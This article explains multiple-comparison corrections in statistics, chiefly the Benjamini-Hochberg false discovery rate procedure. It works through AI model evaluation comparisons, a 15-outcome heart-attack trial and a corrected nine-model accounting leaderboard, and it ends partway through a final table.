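# The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure in model evaluation, and the case against a significance threshold

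## P-values, thresholds and the problem of many comparisons

Developers and researchers measure AI models by running them on evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a score for each answer. The headline number is usually an average, and it would have been slightly different with another draw of equally suitable questions. Statistical tests help an analyst tell a real difference between two models from one due to chance. But an evaluation that compares many models on many metrics requires dozens or hundreds of tests, and some of those will look convincing through luck alone. In 1995 the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a rule for this situation, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH). It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among those an analyst reports.

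When one evaluation involves many significance tests, how should an analyst correct the resulting p-values? And should analysts apply a threshold to p-values at all, instead of reporting how strong the evidence is?

### One comparison between two models

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compares two fictional language models, Galleon and Dreadnought, on the 5,000 questions of MATH, a test of mathematical reasoning. Galleon answers 65.5 percent correctly and Dreadnought 63.0 percent. The effect size in natural units is the difference between these scores, 2.5 percentage points, though some analysts prefer a standardised effect size.

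Miller treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool. A model's true score is its average over the whole pool. The null hypothesis, the claim under test, is that the two models have the same true score. Even if they do, the observed gap would rarely be exactly zero, because it varies with the questions drawn. The standard error measures how far the observed gap typically is from the true gap. For Galleon and Dreadnought the standard error is 0.7 points, so the observed gap is about 3.6 standard errors from zero.

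The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions hold. The two-sided p-value for a gap of 3.6 standard errors is below 0.001. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives p-values of 0.32 (very weak evidence) for one standard error, 0.05 for 1.96, and less than one in a million for five.

Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a small p-value counts against the whole set of assumptions used to calculate it and does not show which one is wrong. The true scores may differ, but the analyst may also have treated related groups of questions as independent, or someone may have run twenty comparisons and presented the smallest p-value. The p-value is also not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, because the calculation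 assumes that it is true.

Many researchers fix a significance threshold in advance, written α and usually set at 0.05, and reject the null hypothesis if the p-value is at or below it. Each rejection is called a discovery. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a false positive, or false discovery, and missing a real difference is a false negative. With α at 0.05, a test of a true null hypothesis produces a false positive 5 percent of the time if all the test's assumptions hold. The chance that a given discovery is false can differ from 5 percent, because it also depends on what share of the tested null hypotheses are true and how often the tests reject the false ones.

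Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when it exists. It rises with the number of questions, and Miller gives a formula for planning. If v is the variance of the per-question difference between the models and δ the gap worth detecting, then an analyst who wants 80 percent power at α = 0.05 needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / δ²

questions. With a plausible v of 1/9 and a gap of three points, n comes to about 969. To detect half that gap takes four times as many.

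HumanEval, a coding test, has only 164 questions. Dreadnought leads there by 3.1 points, a wider margin than Galleon's on MATH, but the standard error is 2.1 points and the p-value is about 0.14. This p-value does not show that the two models code equally well, as a confidence interval makes clear. The usual 95 percent interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the observed gap to 1.96 above it. On MATH, it puts Galleon between 1.2 and 3.8 points ahead. On HumanEval, it puts Galleon between 7.2 points behind and 1.0 ahead, so the data are compatible with no difference and also with a large one.

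Greenland and colleagues describe the 95 percent confidence interval as the range of gaps that would each get a p-value above 0.05 if tested in place of zero. Over many valid uses, 95 percent of such intervals contain the true gap, but this does not mean that any single interval has a 95 percent chance of containing it. The review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* reports that a high proportion of respondents overstate the certainty that an interval contains the true value.

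### Why shared questions call for a paired test

Galleon and Dreadnought answered the same questions, and a question that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other. An analyst who treats the two sets of scores as separate samples ignores this correlation. A paired test uses the difference between the models' scores on each question, which cancels much of the variation in difficulty. If A and B are the two average scores, the variance of the gap between them falls from Var(A) + Var(B) to Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B). The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when the same questions are hard for both models.

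On MATH, each model's score has a standard error of 0.7 points. If the models had been tested on separate samples of questions, the gap between their scores would have a standard error of about 1.0 and a p-value of about 0.01. Miller sets the correlation between the two models' scores at 0.5, which lowers the gap's standard error to 0.7 and its p-value to below 0.001, with the same gap and the same number of questions.

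McNemar's test is the standard paired test for right-or-wrong scores. The analyst sets aside every question that both models got right or both got wrong, since these carry no information about a difference, and counts the disagreements. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is like the toss of a fair coin, and the p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. In *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026), Gemini alone chose the right medical specialty for 17 of 546 patient descriptions, and Grok alone for 6. The probability of a split at least that uneven in 23 fair coin tosses is 0.035, so that is the p-value. For larger counts, analysts often use an approximation, described in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), that compares (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) with a chi-square distribution,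 where b and c are the two counts of disagreements. In this example, the approximation gives a p-value of 0.037.

Graded scores, such as marks from 1 to 5, need a different test, often the paired bootstrap. A computer draws questions at random from the evaluation, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original. It keeps both models' scores on each question together and recalculates the average difference. It repeats this many times, 20,000 in *Beyond Answer Voting* (2026), and the middle 95 percent of the recalculated differences serves as a confidence interval. To get a p-value, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) doubles the share of differences above zero or below zero, whichever is smaller.

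The bootstrap needs enough questions. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated small evaluations and measured how often a 95 percent bootstrap interval contained the true difference. For continuous scores, it did so 91.7 percent of the time with 15 questions and 94.5 percent with 100. For right-or-wrong scores, the rates were 62.9 and 88.6 percent. Arawjo advises against using bootstrap intervals at all with fewer than 100 questions.

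### How comparisons multiply

K models make K(K − 1)/2 pairs to compare, so four models give 6 pairs, six give 15 and nine give 36. Comparing each pair on several metrics multiplies the total. *CADEngBench* (2026), a benchmark for computer-aided design, compares eight models, which makes 28 pairs for every metric. Variations in the set-up, such as different prompts, also add comparisons. Arawjo mentions a grid of eight models and five prompts, whose 40 combinations make 780 pairs.

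Suppose that nine models have the same true score, so all 36 pairwise null hypotheses are true, and assume for now that the tests are independent. Each p-value has a 0.95 probability of staying above 0.05, so the probability that all 36 do is 0.95³⁶, or about 0.16. The chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is therefore about 84 percent, and the expected number is 1.8. An analyst who reported only the results below 0.05 would make equally good models appear to differ.

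Statisticians call the probability of at least one false discovery the family-wise error rate, where the family is the set of tests that an analyst corrects together. The 84 percent is too high for a real leaderboard, because tests that share a model are not independent. If the questions happen to favor Galleon, it gains against every rival at once. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, ran 2,000 simulations of four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. The six pairwise tests would have a family-wise error rate of 26 percent if they were independent, but the simulated rate was 19 percent because the false positives were concentrated in fewer runs. That is still nearly four times the 5 percent that a reader would assume from the threshold.

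### The Bonferroni and Holm rules

The Bonferroni correction is the simplest way to hold the family-wise error rate at or below α:

1. Count the tests in the family, m.
2. Divide α by m.
3. Reject every null hypothesis whose p-value is at most α/m.

For 36 tests at α = 0.05, the Bonferroni limit of α/m is about 0.0014. A true null hypothesis has at most an α/m chance of producing a p-value that small, and the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. The chance of any false positive across m tests is therefore at most α, even if the tests depend on each other. In Mandujano Reyes's simulation, the correction reduced the error rate from 19 to 4 percent.

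Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, showed that an analyst can keep the same protection and relax the limit along the way:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/m. If it is larger, stop and reject nothing.
3. Otherwise reject that null hypothesis, then compare the second p-value with α/(m − 1), the third with α/(m − 2), and so on.
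4. At the first p-value above its limit, stop, and leave that null hypothesis and all the later ones standing.

The looser limits still keep the chance of rejecting any true null hypothesis at or below α. If t of the m null hypotheses are true, the analyst can make at most m − t correct rejections before the first incorrect one, so the limit at that point is at most α/t. By Bonferroni's argument, the chance that any of the t true hypotheses produces a p-value that small is at most α.

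An invented family of four tests shows where the two rules part:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Bonferroni | Holm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | reject | reject |
| 2 | 0.014 | 0.0125 | 0.0167 | do not reject | reject |
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 | do not reject | stop |
| 4 | 0.040 | 0.0125 | 0.0500 | do not reject | do not reject |

The fourth p-value is under its own Holm limit, but the analyst has already stopped.

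Papers often give Holm-adjusted p-values, which readers can compare directly with α. For m comparisons, an analyst multiplies the smallest p-value by m, the next by m − 1 and so on, raises any result smaller than the one before it to equal that one, and caps everything at 1. The p-value for Gemini against Grok was the second smallest of four, so it rises from 0.035 to 0.104 and is no longer significant. An uncorrected bootstrap interval on the same data puts Gemini 0.4 to 3.9 points ahead, so a reader who saw only the interval would conclude that the difference was significant.

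Both rules protect against false positives but reduce statistical power. With 36 comparisons, Bonferroni raises the significance threshold from 1.96 standard errors to about 3.2. Galleon's lead on MATH would still be significant, but a lead of 2.2 points with the same standard error would not. Adding questions can restore the lost power. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates that a Bonferroni correction for 40 pairs multiplies the required number of questions by about 2.11. By the same arithmetic, Miller's 969 questions would become roughly 2,000 for 36 comparisons.

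Holm's rule loses less power than Bonferroni's, but the difference depends on the family of tests. Vickerstaff, Omar and Ambler (2019), in *Methods to adjust for multiple comparisons*, simulated a clinical trial with four uncorrelated outcomes, all of which the treatment improved. The power to detect the effect on a given outcome was 80.5 percent without correction, 62.3 percent with Bonferroni and 73.2 percent with Holm. This case favours Holm because each real effect the analyst finds loosens the limit for the next test. The gain was much smaller in Arawjo's simulated model comparisons, which mix true and false null hypotheses. On right-or-wrong scores, the chance of correctly separating the best model from all the others was 21.0 percent with Bonferroni and 21.9 percent with Holm.

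Holm rejects every hypothesis that Bonferroni rejects and sometimes more. The gain may be small, but it requires no extra assumption. Aickin and Gensler (1996), in *Adjusting for multiple testing when reporting research results*, called Holm uniformly better and suspected that researchers neglected it because textbooks described it in terms of rejecting hypotheses rather than adjusting p-values.

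Neither correction can show which of the discarded results were real. Mandujano Reyes also compared six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Five of the 15 pairs had p-values under 0.05, and three of those remained significant under either correction. The other two may have been due to chance, or they may have been real differences that 1,497 questions were too few to establish at the stricter limit.

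## Fifteen outcomes of a heart-attack trial: how the procedure works

In 1992 Neuhaus and colleagues published a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 patients with heart attacks. One group received rt-PA on a new schedule that delivered more of the dose early, and the other received a standard course of APSAC. Fewer of the rt-PA patients died in hospital (p = 0.0095), and Neuhaus and colleagues concluded that mortality was substantially lower with rt-PA.

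Mortality was one of 15 outcomes in the same part of the trial, which covered cardiac and other events after treatment began. A Bonferroni correction at α = 0.05 sets the p-value limit for each of the 15 tests at 0.0033, so the mortality result fails. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) used these 15 p-values to introduce a rule under which the mortality result passes.

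### The gap between Bonferroni and no correction

Neuhaus and colleagues reported their p-values without correction, as most medical researchers did. Benjamini and Hochberg cite surveys of leading medical journals that found researchers overlooked multiple comparisons and so tended to exaggerate the differences between treatments. Corrections had existed since the early 1950s, and some journals and the US Food and Drug Administration required them, but few researchers used them by choice.

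Benjamini and Hochberg thought the researchers had some reason to avoid the existing corrections for multiple testing. Many of the older methods suited only normally distributed statistics from comparisons of several treatments, although newer ones needed only the p-values. All these methods greatly reduced statistical power. They also guarded against even one false discovery, which was often more protection than researchers needed.

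Analysts need to control the chance of making even one false discovery when a single error can overturn the conclusion. If several new treatments are compared with a standard one, and a hospital adopts one that performs significantly better, its choice may be a false discovery. An analyst who picks one model from a leaderboard faces a similar risk. But when a trial compares two treatments on 15 outcomes, the overall conclusion can be sound even if one of several apparent benefits is false. A chemist who screens compounds for drug development can also tolerate some false leads, as long as they don't take up too much of the follow-up work. Benjamini and Hochberg argued that in such cases each error does less harm as the number of discoveries grows, so the analyst should limit the share of discoveries that are false.

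Benjamini and Hochberg built on two earlier papers. Simes (1986) proposed a test of the claim that all m null hypotheses are true. The analyst sorts the p-values and rejects this claim if, at any rank i, the p-value is at most i × α/m. Simes also suggested, as an exploratory idea, that the same limits might show which individual hypotheses to reject, but Hommel (1988) showed that this use does not control the family-wise error rate. Soric (1989) called a rejected null hypothesis a "discovery" and divided the expected number of false discoveries by the number of discoveries. Benjamini and Hochberg turned a ratio of this kind into an error rate and proved that Simes's limits control it. According to *Asymptotic Results on Adaptive False Discovery Rate Controlling Procedures* (2010), Seeger reported in 1968 that Eklund had already used the procedure in the early 1960s.

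### Defining the false discovery rate

Benjamini and Hochberg sort the m hypotheses by whether they are true and whether the analyst rejects them:

| | Not rejected | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True null hypotheses | U | V | m₀ |
| False null hypotheses | T | S | m − m₀ |
| Total | m − R | R | m |

The analyst knows only m and R. V is the number of false discoveries, so V/R is the share of discoveries that are false, and Benjamini and Hochberg count this share as zero when there are no discoveries. The false discovery rate (FDR) is its expected value:

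FDR = E(V/R)

The E stands for an average over many imagined repetitions of the whole study. Suppose every repetition produced 20 discoveries and exactly one of them was false. The family-wise error rate would be 100 percent, but the FDR would be 5 percent.

If all the null hypotheses are true, every discovery is false, so V/R equals 1 whenever there is a discovery, and the FDR equals the family-wise error rate. If some null hypotheses are false, the FDR is no higher than the family-wise error rate, because V/R is at most 1 in a run with a false discovery and 0 in any other run. Bonferroni and Holm therefore control the FDR too, and a rule that controls only the FDR can reject more hypotheses.

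The definition depends on counting an empty list as zero. Benjamini and Hochberg considered averaging V/R over only the runs that produce a discovery. But when all the null hypotheses are true, every discovery is false, so that average is 1 under any rule that ever rejects anything, and no such rule could hold it at 5 percent.

### Running the procedure on the 15 p-values

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) needs only the p-values and a target level q, the FDR that the analyst is willing to accept:

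1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Start with the largest and compare the p-value at each rank i with i × q/m.
3. At the first p-value that is at or below its limit, stop. Reject its null hypothesis and those of all the smaller p-values.
4. If no p-value meets its limit, reject nothing.

There is no fixed convention for q. Bradley Efron's textbook chapter *False Discovery Rate Control* notes that 0.1 seems to be popular, but Benjamini and Hochberg used 0.05 for the trial:

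| Rank | p-value | Holm limit | BH limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0036 | 0.0067 |
| 3 | 0.0019 | 0.0038 | 0.0100 |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 0.0042 | 0.0133 |
| 5 | 0.0201 | 0.0045 | 0.0167 |
| 6 | 0.0278 | 0.0050 | 0.0200 |
| 7 | 0.0298 | 0.0056 | 0.0233 |
| 8 | 0.0344 | 0.0063 | 0.0267 |
| 9 | 0.0459 | 0.0071 | 0.0300 |
| 10 | 0.3240 | 0.0083 | 0.0333 |
| 11 | 0.4262 | 0.0100 | 0.0367 |
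| 12 | 0.5719 | 0.0125 | 0.0400 |
| 13 | 0.6528 | 0.0167 | 0.0433 |
| 14 | 0.7590 | 0.0250 | 0.0467 |
| 15 | 1.0000 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

BH works up from the bottom of the table. The p-values at ranks 15 to 5 are all above their BH limits. The first to pass is mortality at rank 4, with a p-value of 0.0095 against a limit of 0.0133, so BH rejects four null hypotheses. Bonferroni rejects three, which concern allergic reactions and two aspects of bleeding. Holm rejects the same three, because 0.0095 is above its fourth limit of 0.0042. A rule that Hochberg published in 1988, which uses Holm's limits but starts from the largest p-value, also rejects these three. With no correction, nine results would count as significant.

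BH and Holm have the same limits at both ends of the table. The ratio between their limits is largest at rank 8, where BH's is more than four times Holm's. Under BH, whether the mortality result passes also depends on the other results. It passes because three smaller p-values put it at rank 4, where the limit is four times Bonferroni's. If those three outcomes had shown no difference between the treatments, mortality would have been at rank 1 with a limit of 0.0033, and BH would have rejected nothing.

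### Adjusted p-values

Running BH at a single level gives only a yes or a no for each hypothesis. The adjusted p-value is more informative, because it is the smallest target level at which BH would reject that hypothesis. Many papers call it a q-value. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, gives a general recipe for such adjustments, which for BH becomes:

1. Multiply each p-value by m and divide by its rank.
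2. Work upward from the largest p-value. If a result is greater than the adjusted value of the next larger p-value, lower it to equal that value.
3. Cap everything at 1.

For the trial, these steps give:

| Rank | p-value | 15 × p-value / rank | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0030 | 0.0030 |
| 3 | 0.0019 | 0.0095 | 0.0095 |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 0.0356 | 0.0356 |
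| 5 | 0.0201 | 0.0603 | 0.0603 |
| 6 | 0.0278 | 0.0695 | 0.0639 |
| 7 | 0.0298 | 0.0639 | 0.0639 |
| 8 | 0.0344 | 0.0645 | 0.0645 |
| 9 | 0.0459 | 0.0765 | 0.0765 |
| 10 | 0.3240 | 0.4860 | 0.4860 |
| 11 | 0.4262 | 0.5812 | 0.5812 |
| 12 | 0.5719 | 0.7149 | 0.7149 |
| 13 | 0.6528 | 0.7532 | 0.7532 |
| 14 | 0.7590 | 0.8132 | 0.8132 |
| 15 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |

Step 2 changes only the sixth value, from 0.0695 to 0.0639. Suppose the analyst had chosen q = 0.064. The sixth p-value, 0.0278, would be above its limit of 0.0256, but the seventh, 0.0298, would be just below its limit of 0.0299. BH would stop at rank 7 and reject all seven hypotheses, including the sixth. Holm's adjustment, which starts from the smallest p-value, raises out-of-order values instead of lowering them.

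A reader can compare the last column with any target level. Four values are at most 0.05 and nine are at most 0.10, so BH at q = 0.10 would reject the same nine hypotheses as an uncorrected threshold of 0.05. Hemerik warns against choosing the level after seeing the adjusted p-values, because that may invalidate the guarantee. An adjusted p-value is also meaningful only within its family of tests, since adding or removing tests changes it even if the outcome's own data stay the same. The analyst therefore has to decide which tests belong together.

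### Why the procedure controls the false discovery rate

Benjamini and Hochberg proved by induction that BH keeps the FDR at or below q when the tests are independent. A shorter argument leaves out one p-value at a time. *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (Wang, 2022) gives a version of it, and *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (2026) credits the approach to Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001).

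Suppose hypothesis i is a true null with p-value pᵢ, and let Rᵢ be the number of discoveries BH would make if pᵢ were replaced with zero. Rᵢ is at least 1, since BH always rejects a hypothesis whose p-value is zero. Rᵢ depends only on the other m − 1 p-values.

In the real data, BH rejects hypothesis i exactly when pᵢ ≤ q × Rᵢ/m, and in that case the number of discoveries, R, equals Rᵢ. Suppose first that BH rejects hypothesis i. Then pᵢ is among the R smallest p-values, and setting it to zero can only change the order within that group. The larger p-values keep their ranks and still exceed their limits, so Rᵢ = R.

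Now suppose that pᵢ ≤ q × Rᵢ/m. In the altered run, Rᵢ of the p-values are at or below q × Rᵢ/m. Restoring pᵢ to its real value keeps it within that limit, so at least Rᵢ p-values are still within it, and BH rejects all the corresponding hypotheses, including hypothesis i.

The false share V/R is a sum over the true null hypotheses, in which each one adds 1/R if BH rejects it and nothing otherwise. Hypothesis i therefore adds 1/Rᵢ when pᵢ ≤ q × Rᵢ/m. Suppose that Rᵢ has some value r. If the tests are independent, r carries no information about pᵢ, and the p-value of a true null hypothesis is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The probability that pᵢ is at most qr/m is then simply qr/m, and the average contribution of hypothesis i is

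(qr/m) × (1/r) = q/m

The r cancels. More discoveries make the limit looser, but each false discovery then counts for less, and the two effects balance exactly. Every true null hypothesis adds q/m on average, and there are m₀ of them, so

FDR = q × m₀/m

which is never more than q. Some tests, such as McNemar's, can produce only certain p-values, and for them the result is an upper bound instead of an equality. The argument uses independence only where r carries no information about pᵢ. The trial's 15 outcomes came from the same patients and do not strictly meet that condition, though the bound often survives dependence.

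### As many discoveries as the bound allows

The paper's second theorem gives another way to understand the rule. Suppose that the analyst rejects every hypothesis with a p-value at or below some cut-off α. On average this produces at most αm false discoveries. Dividing αm by r(α), the number of hypotheses actually rejected, gives a cautious estimate of the false share. Benjamini and Hochberg proved that BH chooses the α that makes r(α) as large as possible, subject to

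αm / r(α) ≤ q

With the usual cut-off of 0.05, the trial yields nine discoveries. At most 0.75 false ones would be expected, so the estimated share of false discoveries is 0.75/9, or 8.3 percent. A cut-off of 0.0095 yields four discoveries and an estimate of 3.6 percent. Including the fifth p-value raises the estimate to 6.0 percent, and the estimate for every longer list also exceeds 5 percent, so BH selects only the first four.

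When the cut-off equals one of the observed p-values, the estimate is that p-value's entry in the third column of the table of adjusted p-values. The theorem also shows that BH chooses its cut-off after seeing the data, to get as many discoveries as possible. Such a search would normally inflate the number of false positives, but the proof already accounts for it, provided that q was fixed in advance.

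### How much power the procedure gains

On real data, a longer list of discoveries could mean more true findings or more false ones. Benjamini and Hochberg therefore ran simulations in which they knew which null hypotheses were true. They tested whether each of 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 independent normal variables had a mean of zero. The null hypothesis was true for three quarters, a half, a quarter or none of the variables. The remaining variables had means at four evenly spaced distances from zero, up to either 5 or 10 standard deviations, and the mix of small and large effects varied. They repeated each simulation 20,000 times and compared the average share of false null hypotheses rejected by Bonferroni, Hochberg's 1988 rule and BH, all at 0.05.

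BH had the most power in every configuration. With four null hypotheses, half true, its power was 0.70 and Bonferroni's was 0.62. With 32 null hypotheses, all false, BH's power was 0.65 and Bonferroni's was 0.42. The advantage grew with the number of tests and the number of false null hypotheses. When at least half of the null hypotheses were false, BH detected up to half of the real effects that Bonferroni missed. BH improved on Bonferroni far more than Hochberg's rule did.

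The example with 32 hypotheses favors BH, because a family with no true null hypotheses cannot produce a false discovery. More generally, much of BH's extra power comes from accepting a weaker guarantee. When every null hypothesis was true, BH was almost as strict as Bonferroni. With 64 tests, it rejected a given true null hypothesis with a probability of about 0.0009, against 0.0008 for Bonferroni. BH becomes more lenient only when the family contains enough small p-values.

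BH also rejects more null hypotheses in larger real datasets. Hemerik tested 279 possible influences on house prices in Ames, Iowa. At 0.05, Holm's method rejected 36 null hypotheses and BH rejected 58. In a study of 6,033 genes described in *False Discovery Rate Control*, Hochberg's rule identified 9 genes at 0.1 and BH identified 28. Nobody knows how many of BH's additional discoveries are real.

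### An average, not the error share in one list

A target level of 0.05 means that the false share of discoveries averages at most 5 percent over repetitions of the trial, counting repetitions with no discoveries as zero. The share in a particular list can differ from that average. This trial's list has four discoveries, so its false share can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. If all the null hypotheses were true and the tests were independent, 95 percent of repetitions would produce an empty list, and in the other 5 percent every discovery would be false.

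The false share also varies in long lists, though less. Efron simulated 3,000 independent tests, of which 2,850 had true null hypotheses, and ran BH 1,000 times at q = 0.1. The average false share was 0.095, which equals q × m₀/m. Its standard deviation was 0.038, so lists with a false share of 6 or 13 percent were common. Correlation between tests can widen this spread a great deal even when the average hardly moves, as Sun (2026) explains in *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*.

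The limit q on the average false share also gives a little assurance about a single list. If the false share is at least γ with probability P, the average is at least γ × P, so P is at most q/γ. At q = 0.05, the chance that at least half of the list is false is therefore at most 10 percent. Hemerik points out that methods designed to keep the false share low with high probability give a stronger guarantee than FDR control.

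### Storey's estimate of the number of true null hypotheses

Another option is to estimate the share of these rejections that are false. BH's estimate, αm/r(α), is cautious because it treats all m null hypotheses as true. A better estimate would replace m with m₀, the number of true null hypotheses, which the analyst does not know.

Storey (2002) estimated it from the large p-values, developing an earlier idea of Schweder and Spjøtvoll. False null hypotheses tend to produce small p-values, so most of the p-values above some point λ, such as 0.5, should come from true ones. The p-values of true null hypotheses are spread evenly, so a share 1 − λ of them should lie above λ. Soloff, Xiang and Fithian (2022), in *The edge of discovery*, give a later version of the estimate, which adds 1 to the count so that the result can never be zero:

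estimated m₀/m = (1 + number of p-values above λ) / ((1 − λ) × m)

Four of the trial's p-values are above 0.5, so the estimated share of true null hypotheses is 5/7.5, or two thirds, which is about 10 of the 15. With the cut-off at 0.0095, these 10 would produce about 0.095 false discoveries on average. The estimated false share among the four discoveries falls from 3.6 to 2.4 percent.

The analyst can also use the estimate to reject more hypotheses. Since the FDR of BH is q × m₀/m, running BH at q divided by the estimated m₀/m should bring the FDR up to about q. For the trial, the new level is 0.075, at which BH rejects eight hypotheses instead of four.

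With only 15 tests, the estimate is fragile. If the eleventh p-value had been 0.52 instead of 0.43, the estimate would have risen to 0.8 and the number of discoveries would have dropped from eight to five. The method's guarantee also requires independence. The choice between the estimate and the cautious value of 1 matters less in large screening studies, because nearly all the null hypotheses are true. Efron remarks that the difference between 0.9 and 1 is quite small in practice.

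Efron prefers to treat the false discovery rate as an estimate rather than a test. If a list has 50 discoveries and an estimated false discovery rate of 0.1, about five of them are probably false. This claim is weaker than saying that all 50 are real, but much stronger than saying that at least one is.

### The chance that one discovery is false

Even an accurate figure for the whole list would not apply equally to every result in it, because a p-value of 0.0001 is much stronger evidence than one that barely passes. Soloff and colleagues repeated the simulations from the 1995 paper and found that, in some settings, the discovery with the largest p-value was false more than 30 percent of the time, even though BH held the FDR at 5 percent.

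Efron and colleagues introduced a measure for individual results in 2001, the local false discovery rate. It is the probability that a null hypothesis is true, given its exact p-value. The calculation assumes that each null hypothesis is true with some probability π₀, which plays the role of m₀/m. True null hypotheses have evenly spread p-values, and false ones have p-values that cluster near zero. If f(t) is the density of all the p-values at the value t, meaning how thickly they are packed there, then

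local false discovery rate at t = π₀ / f(t)

In one of the distributions that Soloff and colleagues use, the local false discovery rate at the cut-off is well above the average for all discoveries. Suppose that 80 percent of null hypotheses are true and that the p-values of the false ones have density 0.25 × t^(−0.75), which rises steeply toward zero. In a very large family, BH at q = 0.05 rejects every hypothesis with a p-value up to about 0.0023, and 4 percent of those discoveries are false. At the cut-off, the overall density f(t) is 5.6, so the local false discovery rate is 0.8/5.6, or about 14 percent. The average is lower because many of the rejected p-values are much smaller than the cut-off.

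Soloff and colleagues set the limit on a result's local false discovery rate by weighing the harm of a false discovery against the good of a true one. If one false discovery does as much harm as ω true discoveries do good, the analyst should keep a result only when its local rate is at most 1/(1 + ω). A limit of 5 percent on each discovery therefore means that one false discovery does as much harm as 19 true ones do good. With that weighting, a list with an average rate of 5 percent would do as much harm as good, so an analyst who is content with that average must be willing to accept a higher rate for the weakest discovery.

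π₀ and f are unknown, and a short list of p-values gives little information about either. Soloff and colleagues propose a rule that doesn't require estimating them. The analyst chooses a level ℓ, finds the rank k at which the k-th smallest p-value minus ℓ × k/m is lowest, and rejects the k hypotheses with the smallest p-values. If every difference is above zero, the analyst rejects nothing. For independent tests, the last discovery is false with probability π₀ × ℓ, counting runs with no discoveries as no error.

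For the 15 heart-attack outcomes, the rule at ℓ = 0.05 rejects the three hypotheses about allergic reactions and bleeding, but not the one about mortality. It rejects the mortality hypothesis only when ℓ reaches about 0.098, and it then rejects the next four hypotheses as well. Mortality's adjusted p-value was 0.036, but that number describes the whole list of four discoveries, of which mortality is the weakest.

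## Thirty-six comparisons among nine models: correcting a leaderboard

In the heart-attack trial, BH made four discoveries among 15 outcomes. But on a leaderboard of AI models, most of the models may really differ, some by a lot, leaving only a few neighbors in the ranking in doubt. Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) corrected a leaderboard of this kind in *APEX-Accounting*. Their benchmark has 160 bookkeeping tasks, such as reconciling accounts and posting invoices, set in ten invented companies. Accountants wrote an average of 13.7 pass-or-fail criteria for each task, and a language model does the grading. A model's score is the percentage of criteria it meets, averaged over three runs of each task.

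Nine models make 36 pairs. For each pair, Benchek and colleagues calculated the difference in score on every task that both models had completed, which left 156 to 160 tasks. They ran a paired t-test on these differences and applied BH to the 36 p-values at a target level of 0.05. Thirty-four gaps survived. The eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking include all the doubtful ones:

| Higher model | Lower model | Gap (points) | Adjusted p-value |
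|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-Fable-5 | Muse-Spark-1.1 | 3.8 | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Muse-Spark-1.1 | GPT-5.6-Sol | 1.2 | above 0.05 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | Claude-Opus-4.8 | 3.7 | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Claude-Opus-4.8 | GLM-5.2 | 5.0 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| GLM-5.2 | Grok-4.5 | 1.9 | above 0.05 |
| Grok-4.5 | Kimi-K2.7-Code | 3.8 | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | Gemini-3.1-Pro | 4.6 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | Qwen3.5-397B | 8.1 | below 0.001 |

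Benchek and colleagues call two pairs of models statistically indistinguishable. The 95 percent interval for the difference in scores runs from −2.9 to 5.1 points for Muse-Spark-1.1 against GPT-5.6-Sol, and from −1.6 to 5.4 for GLM-5.2 against Grok-4.5. Three other gaps, including the one between first and second place, are only narrowly significant after correction. Every pair two or more places apart has an adjusted p-value below 0.01.

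Two features of the benchmark's design may matter as much to the three narrow gaps as the choice of correction, and no correction for multiple comparisons fixes either. First, the tasks come in groups of 16 about the same company, but the t-test treats them as independent. In simulations by Mandujano Reyes, allowing for such groups raised the standard error of a single model's score by a factor of 1.4 to 2.1. Pairing may remove some of this effect, but if the standard errors of the gaps rose by a factor of 1.4, all three p-values would be above 0.05. Second, Benchek and colleagues selected tasks on which Claude-Opus-4.8, Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.5 had scored badly. They acknowledge that this may have lowered those models' scores, so the 3.7-point gap between Claude-Opus-4.8 and GPT-5.6-Sol may partly reflect how the tasks were selected.

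### What each rule requires of the 34th p-value

For BH to reject 34 of 36 null hypotheses, the 34th smallest p-value must be at most 34 × 0.05/36, or 0.0472. The other rules set lower limits at the same rank:

| Rule | Limit for the 34th p-value | Standard errors from zero | Gap needed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.0500 | 1.96 | 3.5 |
| BH | 0.0472 | 1.98 | 3.6 |
| Holm | 0.0167 | 2.39 | 4.3 |
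| Bonferroni | 0.0014 | 3.20 | 5.8 |

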